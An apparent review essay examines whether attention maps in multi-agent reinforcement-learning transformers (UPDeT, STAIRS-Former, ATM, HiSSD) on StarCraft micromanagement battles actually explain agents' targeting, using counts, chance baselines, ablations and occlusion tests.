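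Without those counts, the three pictures could occur even if attention were unrelated to what the agent does. If the agent fires at 70 per cent of the steps where the enemy block is brightest and at 70 per cent of the other steps, the map is useless for predicting whether it fires. A researcher could still easily find a step where the block was bright and the agent was firing. The choice of the weakest enemy is also little evidence of planning, because an agent that picked at random among three enemies in range would choose the weakest a third of the time.

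Hu and colleagues credit UPDeT's results to self-attention combined with its way of assigning actions to tokens. They also tested two transformers that lacked the full scheme. One pooled its outputs into a single summary before scoring the actions and did worse than a recurrent network. The other, a plain transformer, failed to beat the enemies. Both have attention layers that could also be printed as maps, so these win-rate experiments show that the assignment of actions matters, but not that the weights reveal what an agent is doing.

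Hu and colleagues end the discussion more cautiously. They suggest that researchers could modify an agent's character if they found a strong mapping between the attention matrix and the policy, which implies that Hu's team had not yet found one.

### STAIRS-Former from first contact to the last exchange

Jeon and colleagues give a much fuller illustration with their own network, STAIRS-Former. Their maps show each unit separately, so a reader can see which enemy receives the weight. In 3m, each agent has eight tokens: its own, three for enemies, two for teammates and two history tokens. The network updates one history token at every step and the other at every third step.

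The commentary follows one battle from step 0 to step 21 and discusses six of its steps. It mixes three kinds of statement, which the table separates.

| Step | Where the weight goes | What happens in the battle | Purpose that Jeon and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All agents attend mainly to themselves | The battle begins | Stabilizing local information |
| 4 | Agents 0 and 2 attend to enemies, agent 1 to itself and its history | Agents 0 and 2 meet the enemies first | Agent 1 infers what it cannot see |
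| 8 | All attend to enemies, and agents 1 and 2 also to agent 0 | Agent 0 has been weakened | Protecting agent 0 |
| 9 | Agent 0 attends to its history | Agent 0 has retreated while the others keep attacking | Agent 0 decides whether to counterattack, and the others monitor it |
| 14 | Agents 0 and 1 attend to each other | Agent 1 is close to death, and the team fires on enemies 1 and 2 | None for this step |
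| 21 | Described only through the firing | Agent 1 is dead, and agents 0 and 2 fire at enemy 2 | Shifting attention between protection and attack |

Anyone with the maps and a recording of the battle could check the middle columns. The purposes in the last column need further evidence.

Jeon and colleagues claim that agents 1 and 2 attend to agent 0 at step 8 to protect it. Marines in SMAC can only move, stop or shoot, so protection would have to take the form of one of those actions, such as shooting the enemy that is firing at agent 0. The observation does not include which unit each enemy is shooting at, so the policy would have to infer this from positions and falling health. Jeon and colleagues don't test whether agents 1 and 2 would have acted differently if agent 0 had been healthy.

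Agent 0's token includes its last action, which could help the other two agents join its attack or avoid wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die. The token also includes agent 0's health, which helps the network predict the team's future reward. Either could explain the weight on agent 0 even if the policy had learned nothing about protecting teammates.

The explanation for step 9 has a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues say agent 0 draws on its history tokens to decide whether to counterattack or withdraw. But its retreat may have taken the enemies out of view, and the history tokens could then have acted as an attention sink, receiving the weight that would otherwise have gone to the enemies. Knowing which enemies agent 0 could see at step 9 would help distinguish these explanations.

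The two papers also show how easy it is to fit an interpretation to an attention map. At the start of a 3m battle, UPDeT's agent attends most to its allies, while STAIRS-Former's agents attend most to themselves. Each paper presents its pattern as sensible for that stage. When UPDeT's agent attends to itself later in the battle, Hu and colleagues interpret this as an effort to stay alive, but STAIRS-Former's agents do the same at step 0, before any unit has taken damage. The two networks may well have learned to use their tokens differently, but neither paper stated in advance what the map should look like at each stage, so almost any pattern could have received a favourable explanation.

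### The focus-fire battle

An appendix to the STAIRS-Former paper describes a second 3m battle, which better supports reading a bright enemy on the map as the target. It proceeds much like the first until step 4. At step 8, all three agents attend strongly to enemy 2, which dies soon afterwards. Agent 0, which retreated in the first battle, keeps fighting and is dead by step 12. Agents 1 and 2 then shift their attention to their history tokens, and Jeon and colleagues describe this as a period of reassessment. By step 22, the two survivors attend to enemy 0, the last one left.

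The maps at step 8 highlight one of several enemies, enemy 2, which then dies, as we would expect if the agents attended to their targets. But its death does not show that all three agents were firing at it at step 8. The evidence would be more convincing if the paper listed which enemy each agent attacked at each step.

Step 22 adds almost no evidence. Only one enemy is alive, so an agent that shoots must shoot at that enemy, and we know its target without the map. Steps like this should not count as evidence that the map identifies targets.

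Jeon and colleagues also write that the decision to focus fire resulted in the strong emphasis on enemy 2. But within a single step, the network computes the attention weights before the action scores, so a decision can influence attention only at later steps, for example through the history tokens or the record of teammates' last actions. The maps from steps 5 to 7 might show whether the agents attended to enemy 2 before they began to shoot it or only after a teammate had started, but the discussion skips those steps.

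Jeon and colleagues don't explain in either discussion how they chose the battle. The first discussion includes steps 8 and 9 but nothing between 14 and 21, and this uneven spacing suggests that they picked the steps for what happens in them. When they explain the heatmaps, they also don't specify which attention calculation they drew. With the settings they list, STAIRS-Former has two layers and applies the first one twice, so it computes attention three times per step.

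Jeon and colleagues reduce the problem of hand-picked moments with two further sets of figures. One set shows maps at every fifth step in three other scenarios, including four Marines against four and eight against nine. They report that these maps consistently highlight "critical tokens" but give no rule for deciding which tokens are critical at a given step, so a reader can't tell what would have counted as a failure.

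The other set averages the maps over whole episodes. This avoids having to choose moments, but it also removes most of the information about targets. An agent might give 0.6 to its current target and 0.05 to each of the other two enemies, and spend a third of the battle attacking each enemy. Every enemy's average weight would then be 0.23. An agent that gave each enemy 0.23 at every step would produce the same average, although its map never singled out a target. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged maps are less focused than the single-step maps.

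The STAIRS-Former paper concludes that the model's attention is closely aligned with its tactics and that this makes the model interpretable. The focus-fire battle gives some support for the alignment, but the paper does not measure it.

### Maps from networks used only in training

Other papers print attention maps from a critic, a mixing network or another module that no agent uses after training.

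Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention in the critic. One of their tests was a navigation task with four rovers that cannot see their surroundings and four towers that can. Each rover is paired at random with a tower, which guides it by sending one of five messages. Iqbal and Sha fixed the pairing, plotted one rover's attention over the towers, and found that most of the weight went to its partner. They repeated this with other pairings. Their illustration is stronger than the combat examples in one respect, because they knew in advance which tower should matter. But the weights are part of the critic's estimate of future reward, and the rover's policy never uses them. It receives only the rover's own observation, which includes the message. Selective attention in the critic was not always necessary either, since policies trained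 with a critic forced to weigh all other agents equally were competitive in two of the three tasks.

*AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to calculate a separate training reward for each agent in SMAC. Li and colleagues illustrated it on a battle in which each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, which they chose because it has few agents. The Zealots, which are close-combat units, attended mostly to one another, and Li and colleagues linked rises in these weights to moments of cooperation. The maps have columns only for allies, so they can't show attention to an enemy. The weights depend on how similar two agents' processed states and actions are, so two Zealots in similar positions doing similar things could get high weights even if neither was responding to the other.

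*Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, a different group from UPDeT's) puts attention in the mixing network, which combines the agents' action values. Its method, ACORM, summarizes each agent's recent behaviour as a vector called a role representation. The paper prints the weights of four heads at three steps of one battle on MMM2, a scenario in which ten allied units face twelve enemies. One head gave its largest weights to the Medivac, a unit that heals others, and to badly injured soldiers, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues interpreted as a pattern of injury and rescue. They also saw the weights on the two Marauders, a heavier type of infantry, fall over time and suggested that the Marines were taking over the attack. The Marauders' deaths could also explain a fall, and another MMM2 figure in the paper shows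 both dead by step 40. The attention query comes from the history of the full battlefield state, which no agent sees, so the weights show how the mixing network used the agents' roles, not which unit the Medivac or a Marine was responding to.

These networks can still shape a policy, since a critic that attends to one tower may help a rover learn to follow that tower's messages. But to find out whether the rover learned this, a researcher would have to examine its policy, for example by changing the message and seeing whether the rover moves differently.

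### What a single battle can establish

One battle is enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. For example, the claim that an agent always attacks the enemy with the largest weight is false if the agent attacks a different enemy at even one step. Maps can also reveal a fault in the network or the plotting code. If dead units receive most of the weight throughout, or the enemy columns appear in the wrong order, a researcher has good reason to look further. The nearly uniform maps from HiSSD prompted Jeon and colleagues to look for a better design, although uniform attention doesn't by itself mean that an agent chooses its targets badly.

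Illustrations are also a good source of hypotheses. The first STAIRS-Former battle suggests that agents attend more to a teammate as its health falls, and the second suggests that agents' attention converges on an enemy's token shortly before that enemy dies. Researchers could check both hypotheses across hundreds of battles.

Moments picked because they show a pattern can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. Suppose the brightest enemy in an agent's attention map is unrelated to the agent's target and, with three enemies in range, matches it by chance a third of the time. A battle of 25 steps would then contain about eight matches. If the steps were independent, more than 99 battles in 100 would contain at least three, enough to fill a figure like UPDeT's with apparently successful examples.

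Even in a fair sample of steps, a match between attention and target could have more than one explanation. An agent might attend to the nearest enemy and also tend to shoot it, because that enemy is in range. Its map would then match its target in most battles, even if the attention had no effect on its choice. Choosing between these explanations requires situations where they lead to different predictions, and an ordinary battle may contain none.

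Researchers could make their illustrations more informative with little extra work. They could choose the battle, layer and head before looking at the maps, print the maps for every step, and show the target of each agent's attack action beside its attention weights. Readers could then count the matches and failures, leaving out steps where the agent had only one enemy to shoot.

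## One published battle counted step by step

A 2022 paper provides much of the detail that the illustrated battles lack. Yang and colleagues trained ATM agents on 5m_vs_6m, a SMAC scenario in which five Marines fight six, and followed one of them, agent 0, through 30 steps of a battle. In an appendix, they list the entity with the largest attention weight for each step and each action. ATM is an old design for this field, but the record is unusually complete; Jeon and colleagues, writing four years later, discussed only selected steps.

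### What each cell means

ATM has only one transformer block, so within a step there are no indirect paths through other units like those that complicate UPDeT's attention maps. Its 19 tokens in this scenario include three memory slots and six copies of the agent's own token. The table has 11 columns, for stopping, moving in four directions and attacking each of the six enemies. The table omits "no-op", the only action available to a dead agent, which suggests that agent 0 survived all 30 steps.

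Because of action binding, the column for attacking enemy 2 describes the row of attention weights at enemy 2's token. If a cell in that column contains "ally 3", teammate 3 had the largest weight in that row. Yang and colleagues print only the top entity, without its weight, and do not explain how they combined the block's four heads.

A simple way to score such a table is top-entry agreement, the share of cells in which the most heavily weighted entity is the one a reader would expect. In the ATM table, the expected entity for "attack enemy *j*" is enemy *j*. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) applied the same idea to a language model. For each word, it took the other word with the most attention as the attention head's prediction of that word's grammatical partner, and compared these predictions with a baseline that always picked the word at a fixed distance. *Do Attention Heads in BERT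 Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also used the largest weight. It found heads that beat the baselines on particular grammatical relations, but none that did significantly better than a trivial baseline on whole sentences.

### Eight matches in 180 cells

The six attack columns contain 180 cells over the 30 steps. In 8 of them, or 4 per cent, the top entity is the enemy that the action would attack. In 31 cells, including those 8, the top entity is an enemy. The rows below show the attack columns at six steps, with matches in bold.

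| Step | Attack 0 | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | memory 1 | memory 1 | **enemy 2** | memory 1 | memory 1 | memory 1 |
| 5 | enemy 4 | enemy 4 | memory 0 | enemy 4 | **enemy 4** | enemy 4 |
| 8 | ally 3 | enemy 2 | ally 1 | **enemy 3** | enemy 2 | enemy 1 |
| 13 | ally 3 | memory 0 | self | memory 0 | self | **enemy 5** |
| 16 | ally 3 | memory 0 | self | memory 0 | self | ally 3 |
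| 24 | ally 0 | self | ally 2 | ally 2 | ally 2 | ally 2 |

Even some of the matches are weak evidence. At step 5, enemy 4's own column matches only because enemy 4 ranks first in five of the six attack columns.

If the top entity were one of the 19 tokens picked at random, we would expect between nine and ten matches in the attack columns, slightly more than the eight observed. The same crude baseline gives expected counts for each group of tokens:

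| Top entity | Attack columns, observed | Attack columns, expected | Move and stop columns, observed | Move and stop columns, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate | 71 | 38 | 89 | 32 |
| A memory slot | 41 | 28 | 17 | 24 |
| The agent's own unit | 37 | 57 | 0 | 47 |
| An enemy | 31 | 57 | 44 | 47 |

The expected numbers for the agent's own unit count all six copies of its token, which the table doesn't distinguish. Treating the copies as one entity would raise the expected number of matches to about 13.

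Enemies come top less often in the attack columns (17 per cent) than in the columns for moving and stopping (29 per cent). Enemy 0 comes top in 34 of the move and stop cells, including 16 of the 30 cells for moving east, but in none of the 180 attack cells. Someone who read only the agent's own rows might conclude that it was dealing with enemy 0 for much of the battle, which the attack rows would not support.

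### The actions agent 0 took

Most of the 180 cells are for attacks that agent 0 did not make, and the mask may have forbidden many of them. The cells for the chosen actions would be a better test. Yang and colleagues print those cells in red, but these counts were made from a plain-text version of the appendix, which does not show colour, so the match rate for chosen attacks is still unknown.

The table still limits what that rate could be. The eight matches fall on eight different steps (3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 13), and agent 0 took one action per step, so at most eight of its attacks can have been matches. There are no matches from step 14 to step 29, so any attack agent 0 made in those 16 steps was on an enemy that was not the top entity in the row behind that attack.

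Enemies that are dead or out of sight explain only part of the low count. As Yang and colleagues describe the network, an enemy's token contains its features and relative position but no identifying number. All enemies that are dead or out of sight would then have identical tokens and identical rows of weights, and therefore the same top entity. At step 16, the six attack columns contain three different entities, each appearing twice, so at most two enemies can have been dead or out of sight.

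By the same reasoning, at most two enemies were absent at each step from 6 to 16, except step 10, when at most three were. At least 43 of the 66 attack cells for those steps must therefore concern enemies that agent 0 could see. Only five of the 66 are matches, so at most 12 per cent of the cells for visible enemies are matches. Some of those enemies may have been too far away to shoot. These figures also rest on the assumption that the code adds no label to tell enemies apart. A recording of the battle could help check that assumption, because the table's first row implies that at least two enemies were already in view at step 0.

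### How Yang and colleagues read the table

Yang and colleagues suggest that the table gives some insight into the agent's decisions. They point out that the attention for the four moves often falls on different entities at the same step, and argue that this fits the different effects of moving in different directions. They don't claim that each attack row identifies its target.

The first part is correct. The four moves have the same top entity at only three steps (2, 26 and 29). The row for moving east has an enemy as its top entity at 23 steps, while the rows for moving north and west never do. If the enemies were to the east, this might mean that the network takes enemies into account before moving towards them.

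But attention would probably differ somewhat between the moves whatever they mean, because by design the numbered copies of the agent's own token have different queries even before training. Stopping and moving south have very different effects, yet they share a top entity at 21 of the 30 steps. To test whether the differences reflect what the moves mean, a researcher could check whether the top entity for moving east tends to stand to the east, and whether the same pattern appears in agents trained from other random starting points.

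Yang and colleagues also write that agent 0 acted on its memory at many steps, which they take as evidence that memory is needed. That claim is about the red cells. Without the colours, the number of such steps could be anywhere from 1 to 21, because every column has a memory slot on top at step 2 and no column does at nine other steps. A memory slot comes top in 58 of the 330 cells, compared with 52 expected if the top token were chosen at random.

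In 49 of those 58 cells, the slot is memory 0. ATM puts its newest memory first, so if the numbering follows that order, memory 0 holds the summary made one step earlier. One of these 49 cells is at step 0, when there was nothing to remember, so the slot may sometimes serve as an attention sink rather than a source of information about the past.

The ablation experiment gives better evidence that memory is useful. ATM trained without any memory slots had a lower median win rate on both 5m_vs_6m and the smaller 4m_vs_5m. This shows that memory helps ATM learn to win, but it doesn't show at which steps the trained agent relies on memory.

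The paper also has heatmaps for all five agents, with one column each for the agent itself, enemies, allies and memory. Yang and colleagues observe that attack actions attend to the agent, its allies and its enemies at the same time, and call this consistent with focused fire. The pattern would be equally consistent with five Marines each shooting at a different enemy, because the heatmaps combine all six enemies into one column.

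### Why a low match rate does not mean the agent ignores its target

A match in this table means that an enemy's token gave its largest weight to itself. This is largely unnecessary, because the residual connection already carries the token's own features to the attack score. Attention is more useful for adding information the token lacks, such as the position of a teammate who could join the attack.

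The rest of the table fits this explanation. The agent's own unit ranks first in 37 attack cells, where the gathering token belongs to an enemy, but in none of the 150 cells for moving and stopping, where the gathering token is a copy of that unit. If tokens mostly gather information from elsewhere, even a policy that relies heavily on each enemy's health and distance would produce few matches.

Counting only the top entity also discards most of the map. The top entity counts the same whether its weight is 0.06, barely above an even share, or 0.60. Suppose enemy 2's row gives 0.21 to teammate 3, the top entity, and 0.20 to enemy 2 itself at every step. The match rate would be zero, even though the two weights are nearly equal.

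The table covers one of five agents in one battle, and Yang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the agent or the battle. Neighbouring steps are also far from independent. The six attack columns have the same top entities at steps 14, 15 and 16, so those 18 cells contain little more information than six. The number of matches could easily have been three or twenty in another battle.

The count does show that a reader cannot assume the top entity in an attack row is the enemy that the action concerns. In this battle, that assumption would have been wrong in 172 of 180 cells, and the table's column headings identify the correct enemy without any attention weights.

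### Counting matches over many battles

Anyone with a trained ATM policy could run a much better count. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend testing SMAC agents on 32 battles at a time with random exploration switched off. If each battle had five agents and lasted 30 steps, 32 battles would give 4,800 decisions, or fewer if some agents died. For each decision, the researcher would save every head's weights, the mask of legal actions and the action taken.

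The count should include only decisions in which the agent attacked and had at least two enemies it could legally have attacked. One possible test is to predict that the agent will attack the legal enemy whose token gives the most weight to itself. Another is to predict that it will attack the legal enemy with the largest weight in the agent's own row for stopping. These tests can give different results, as the treatment of enemy 0 in the published battle suggests, so the researcher should report both.

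Chance depends on how many enemies were in range. If the agent could attack *k*ₜ enemies at decision *t*, and there are *T* decisions, a random guess would be right at a rate of

chance = (1/*T*) Σₜ 1/*k*ₜ

For example, with 100 decisions between two enemies, 100 between four and 200 between five, chance is (50 + 25 + 40)/400, or about 29 per cent. A match rate of 30 per cent would be barely above chance, while the same rate with six enemies always in range would be nearly twice chance. A second baseline could be to always guess the legal enemy that the agents attack most often in other battles, much as a baseline in the BERT study was to always guess a word at a fixed distance. The researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole battles, because steps within a battle resemble one another. Even a high match rate could arise because the agent both attends to and shoots the nearest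 or weakest enemy, and testing for this requires staged battles.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, made a count on this scale in a different game. In Generals.io, each player tries to capture an enemy base, called the general, whose location is hidden at first. The paper's transformer divides the board into 64 patches. Over 2,048 games, about 1.5 million turns, the researchers recorded which patch received the most attention from one head and compared it with the general's true location.

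| Stage of the game | Top patch contains the general | Top patch is the right one or next to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the players meet | 3% | 23% |
| After they meet, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |

A random guess would find the right patch 1.6 per cent of the time and come within one patch of it 12 per cent of the time. This baseline is a little too easy to beat, because the rules place the two generals at least 17 steps apart, which excludes the patches near the player's own base. This exclusion can hardly explain the 32 per cent, because the same rules apply before the players meet, when the head finds the right patch only 3 per cent of the time.

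The head also had the highest average attention on the general's patch of the network's 56 heads, and Straka and colleagues report that most of the others had no clear interpretation. Anyone repeating the exercise with ATM's four heads and several possible rows would need to choose the head and row on one set of battles and test them on another. The Generals.io result shows that an attention map can reliably locate something important to the game, including something the player cannot yet see. Straka and colleagues add that it does not establish that the head plays a causal role in the policy.

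## Comparing agents whose attention differs

If agents need selective attention to choose good targets, an agent with an almost flat attention map should fight badly. Jeon and colleagues make it possible to check this by comparing STAIRS-Former with HiSSD, an earlier method whose maps hardly distinguish between units.

### Flat maps and won battles

*Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Liu, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiSSD, which learns only from recorded battles. Its networks are UPDeT-style transformers, each with a single attention layer.

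Jeon and colleagues trained HiSSD on Marine-Easy, a group of battles between equal numbers of Marines. The agents learned from recordings of 3m, 5m and 10m, and were also tested on seven sizes they had not seen. The printed attention maps come from 3m and from 4m, which was one of the unseen sizes. In both, every token spreads its weight almost evenly over all the tokens. Exactly even weights would be about 0.14 in 3m and 0.11 in 4m. Jeon and colleagues give no numerical measure of how even the weights are.

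They tested both methods with four sets of recordings. The expert set comes from a policy that won 99 per cent of its 3m battles, and the medium set from a policy that won 54 per cent. The medium-expert set combines these two, and the medium-replay set contains battles stored while the medium policy was still learning. The table shows the percentage of test battles won in 3m and 4m.

| Recordings | 3m, HiSSD | 3m, STAIRS-Former | 4m, HiSSD | 4m, STAIRS-Former |
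|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Medium | 67.5 | 85.6 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Medium-expert | 81.3 | 98.8 | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Medium-replay | 87.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 79.4 |

With expert recordings, the two methods differ by about one battle in 160. Across all four sets of recordings, HiSSD is ahead in four of the eight comparisons, level in one and behind in three. Jeon and colleagues don't specify which recordings the agents in the printed attention maps were trained on, so readers can't match the maps to a single row. Liu and colleagues report similar results for HiSSD with expert recordings (99.5 per cent in 3m and 94.4 per cent in 4m), but they use the best score for each task, while Jeon and colleagues use the final score.

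The recordings came from QMIX agents, which in the standard code use a recurrent network with no attention over units. In 5m_vs_6m, the expert QMIX agents won 71.9 per cent of their recorded battles. HiSSD, trained on those recordings and others, won 72.5 per cent on average and STAIRS-Former 70.6 per cent, each with a standard deviation of more than 10 points over five training runs. An agent can evidently win as often with flat attention, or with none, as with selective attention.

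However, winning is only an indirect measure of how well agents choose targets. If three Marines all shoot the lowest-numbered enemy in range, they will often focus their fire without comparing the enemies. SMAC's fixed starting positions make this kind of habit more useful than it would be in SMACv2. Neither paper counts how often its agents attacked the weakest enemy, or the one their teammates were attacking.

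### Harder battles

The 3m and 4m results with expert data are close to the maximum, which could hide an advantage. Two other groups of battles leave more room for a difference to show. Marine-Hard has 12 battles, many with more enemies than allies. Stalker-Zealot has 13 and mixes two unit types, so telling units apart should matter more. The table shows the average win rate for each group.

| Recordings | Marine-Hard, HiSSD | Marine-Hard, STAIRS-Former | Stalker-Zealot, HiSSD | Stalker-Zealot, STAIRS-Former |
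|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 69.7 | 68.4 | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Medium | 49.5 | 57.9 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| Medium-expert | 58.9 | 63.9 | 38.7 | 69.4 |
| Medium-replay | 44.8 | 59.7 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

STAIRS-Former leads in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 31 points, which is the strongest evidence here that selective attention helps. But the average for Marine-Hard with expert data hides large differences in both directions. With seven Marines against eight, HiSSD won 43.1 per cent and STAIRS-Former 25.0, while with 12 against 12, HiSSD won 78.8 per cent and STAIRS-Former 99.4. HiSSD's attention maps, averaged over whole episodes, are diffuse in all three groups, so its attention is flat in both its better and its worse results.

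### Two explanations for a flat map

Jeon and colleagues interpret the flat attention maps as a failure to find the important units, and they attribute this failure to HiSSD's single attention layer. On this view, HiSSD wins easy battles despite the failure but falls behind when the recordings are poor or the armies are mixed.

The other explanation is that HiSSD does distinguish the enemies, but through calculations the map doesn't show. If all the weights were exactly equal, any comparison of enemies would have to use another route, such as a residual connection.

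During a battle, each HiSSD agent runs three separate one-layer transformers. One produces "common skills", vectors meant to describe cooperation in any battle, and another produces "task-specific skills", which help the agent adapt to the current battle. The third, the action decoder, combines the observation with the common skills. A small feed-forward network then produces the actions from the task-specific skills and the decoder's output for each unit. Jeon and colleagues print one attention map per agent and don't identify which transformer it comes from, so it shows at most part of the calculation.

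The parts outside any one map can matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues removed the common skills from HiSSD and trained it on Marine-Hard's expert data, its average win rate in unseen battles fell from 61.2 to 45.8 per cent.

It is less certain that HiSSD has a residual connection. Liu and colleagues write its attention calculation without one, but this may be shorthand. If there is no such connection, small departures from even attention could still be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enemy 1's row gives 0.16 to enemy 1 and 0.14 to enemy 2, while enemy 2's row does the reverse. All the other weights match. If enemy 1's value vector adds 10 to a score at full weight and enemy 2's adds 2, the attack on enemy 1 scores higher by

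0.02 × 10 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.16

An agent that takes the highest-scoring action would attack enemy 1 even if that action scored only slightly higher than the others. On a heatmap with a scale from 0 to 1, both rows would look uniform.

### Why the two methods are hard to compare

STAIRS-Former differs from HiSSD in much more than its attention maps. It has an extra layer and a second history token, which it updates through a recurrent unit. During training, it also drops each teammate's or enemy's token with 10 per cent probability, except the token of the enemy that the recorded action attacks. This prepares the agents for battles with different numbers of units. HiSSD is the larger network, with about 679,000 parameters to STAIRS-Former's 220,000.

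The methods also learn different things from the recordings. HiSSD's action decoder learns to reproduce the recorded actions, while STAIRS-Former learns Q-values with an added incentive to prefer those actions. Part of the reason STAIRS-Former's attention maps are more selective may therefore be that Q-values depend on which side is winning, not that it chooses targets more carefully.

Jeon and colleagues control for one of these differences, depth, by retraining HiSSD with two-layer transformers. The change had little effect on 3m and 4m with expert data, where HiSSD's win rates were 100.0 and 95.6 per cent. Compared with the one-layer version, its win rate averaged over the four sets of recordings rose by about 4 per cent in Marine-Easy and fell by 2 to 3 per cent in the other two groups. They conclude that depth alone does not explain STAIRS-Former's lead.

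They report win rates for this deeper HiSSD but no attention maps, which would have helped test their explanation. If the maps were still flat, having only one layer could not be the main cause of the flatness. If they had become selective, that selectivity would have helped HiSSD little.

In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues changed the attention more directly by dividing the attention scores by a temperature, τ, before applying the softmax. A τ below 1 sharpens the attention, making large weights larger and small ones smaller. In the invented row from the first section, enemy 1's weight of 0.40 would become 0.68 with τ = 0.5 and more than 0.99 with τ = 0.1. The results without sharpening match those of UPDeT-m, a version of UPDeT adapted to recorded battles, so they appear to have modified that network.

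Averaged over the three groups of battles and four sets of recordings, the win rate was 23.5 per cent without sharpening, 25.0 per cent with τ = 0.5 and 19.0 per cent with τ = 0.1. STAIRS-Former averaged 67.4 per cent. With strong sharpening, the agents gave almost all their attention to the history token at every step, so their attention was highly selective but not focused on enemies. Jeon and colleagues argue that useful attention has to change with the situation.

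The experiment is limited because the agents trained with each temperature from the start, and a network can cancel τ = 0.5 by learning queries half as long. The setting therefore makes sharp attention easier to learn but does not enforce it. UPDeT-m was also a weak agent to begin with. The results show that sharper attention is not enough to produce a good policy, but they do not show whether a good policy needs selective attention.

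### Removing parts of STAIRS-Former

Comparing versions of one method avoids many of these differences. Jeon and colleagues removed three parts of STAIRS-Former, separately and together, and retrained it. The spatial module applies attention layers repeatedly, the temporal module handles the two histories, and dropout randomly removes tokens during training. The table shows average win rates over the three groups of battles.

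| Version | Battles seen in training | Unseen battles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.9 | 64.0 |
| Without the temporal module | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Without the spatial module | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Without dropout | 76.0 | 61.8 |
| Without the spatial and temporal modules | 69.0 | 58.7 |
| Without all three | 69.6 | 53.2 |

The spatial module matters most in familiar battles, where removing it lowers performance by 5.5 points. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the agents need rich relations between units. That is plausible, but the module also adds passes through feed-forward networks, which can extract more from an enemy's own features without any information from other tokens.

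Their count of dormant neurons, whose average activity is at most 5 per cent of the average for their layer, fits this alternative. The count rose when they removed the spatial module, so the module may help by putting more of the network to use. To link the lost 5.5 points to attention, Jeon and colleagues would also need to show that the maps became less selective without the module, but they report only win rates and neuron counts for these versions.

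The learning rule had a much larger effect than any of the three parts. UPDeT-m's learning rule discourages high Q-values for actions missing from the recordings. Jeon and colleagues also tested UPDeT-bc, which appears to use STAIRS-Former's learning rule. In Marine-Easy, the average win rate was 34.2 per cent for UPDeT-m and 82.1 per cent for UPDeT-bc. In Marine-Hard, it was 21.1 per cent for UPDeT-m and 46.6 per cent for UPDeT-bc. It is therefore risky to attribute a gap between two methods to their attention unless both learned in the same way.

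### Scrambling the attack actions

An older experiment gives better evidence about where a network stores the information it needs to choose a target. Hu and colleagues kept the attention layers in *UPDeT* but scrambled the action binding, so that attack actions no longer matched the enemies whose tokens produced their scores. Performance fell heavily, to below that of the recurrent network, though they give no figure for the drop in their discussion.

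In principle, attention could have repaired the damage by moving each enemy's features to the token now used to score the attack on that enemy, but the design of the tokens makes this difficult. Suppose the network scores the attack on enemy 1 from enemy 2's token, on enemy 2 from enemy 3's token, and on enemy 3 from enemy 1's token. Enemy 1 has 9 hit points left and the others have 45. To score attacking enemy 1 as a good choice, the network has to move enemy 1's health to enemy 2's token.

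Enemy 2's token can attend to a weak enemy because health is among the features. But in the usual scheme, the tokens contain no enemy numbers, so that token has no direct way to pick out enemy 1. Enemy 3's token can attend to the same weak enemy, and its output now feeds the attack on enemy 2. The network can detect that one enemy is nearly dead without learning which attack action would hit it. Hu and colleagues don't describe how they scrambled the pairs, but a scramble that changed from step to step would be even harder to undo.

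A recurrent network does not have this problem. Its input is one list in which each enemy has a fixed place, so it can learn to connect the first enemy's health with the first attack action. This may be why the scrambled UPDeT did worse. The version of UPDeT that pooled all its outputs before scoring the actions also lost the separate place for each enemy, and it also did worse than the recurrent network.

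These results suggest that UPDeT depends on an enemy's features being present at the token that scores the attack on that enemy. This supports the second explanation of HiSSD's flat maps, since an enemy's token can hold the features that distinguish that enemy from the others even when no column of the map is bright. However, the experiment does not show how the features stay there. They could pass through a residual connection, if UPDeT has one, or through the token's attention weight on itself.

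It also does not show that attention is unimportant in the intact network. An enemy's token does not initially contain the health or last actions of the agent's teammates, and that information reaches it through attention. A policy could therefore use the pairing to identify which enemy each attack would hit, and use attention to decide whether another Marine should join the attack.

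## Removing a teammate and measuring the change in the policy

Two trained agents usually differ in many ways besides their attention, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of attention. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping one trained network and changing its input. If an agent's action probabilities stay the same after a teammate is removed from its observation, its choice did not depend on observing that teammate, even if the teammate's attention weight was high.

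### How occlusion works

In an occlusion test, a researcher runs the policy on an observation, blanks one entity, runs the policy again and compares the two sets of action probabilities. Blanking usually means setting the entity's features to zero.

Suppose a Marine attacks enemy 1 with probability 0.7, attacks enemy 2 with probability 0.2 and retreats with probability 0.1. When the researcher blanks a teammate, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A common measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *p* for the probabilities before blanking and *q* for those after, it is

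KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

= 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.21

The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it has no upper limit. Swapping *p* and *q* here gives 0.23, so the direction matters a little. The researcher repeats the test for each teammate and checks whether the teammates that receive the most attention are also the ones whose removal changes the policy most. UPDeT's agents take the action with the highest Q-value, so a researcher would have to measure how far their Q-values moved or whether the chosen action changed.

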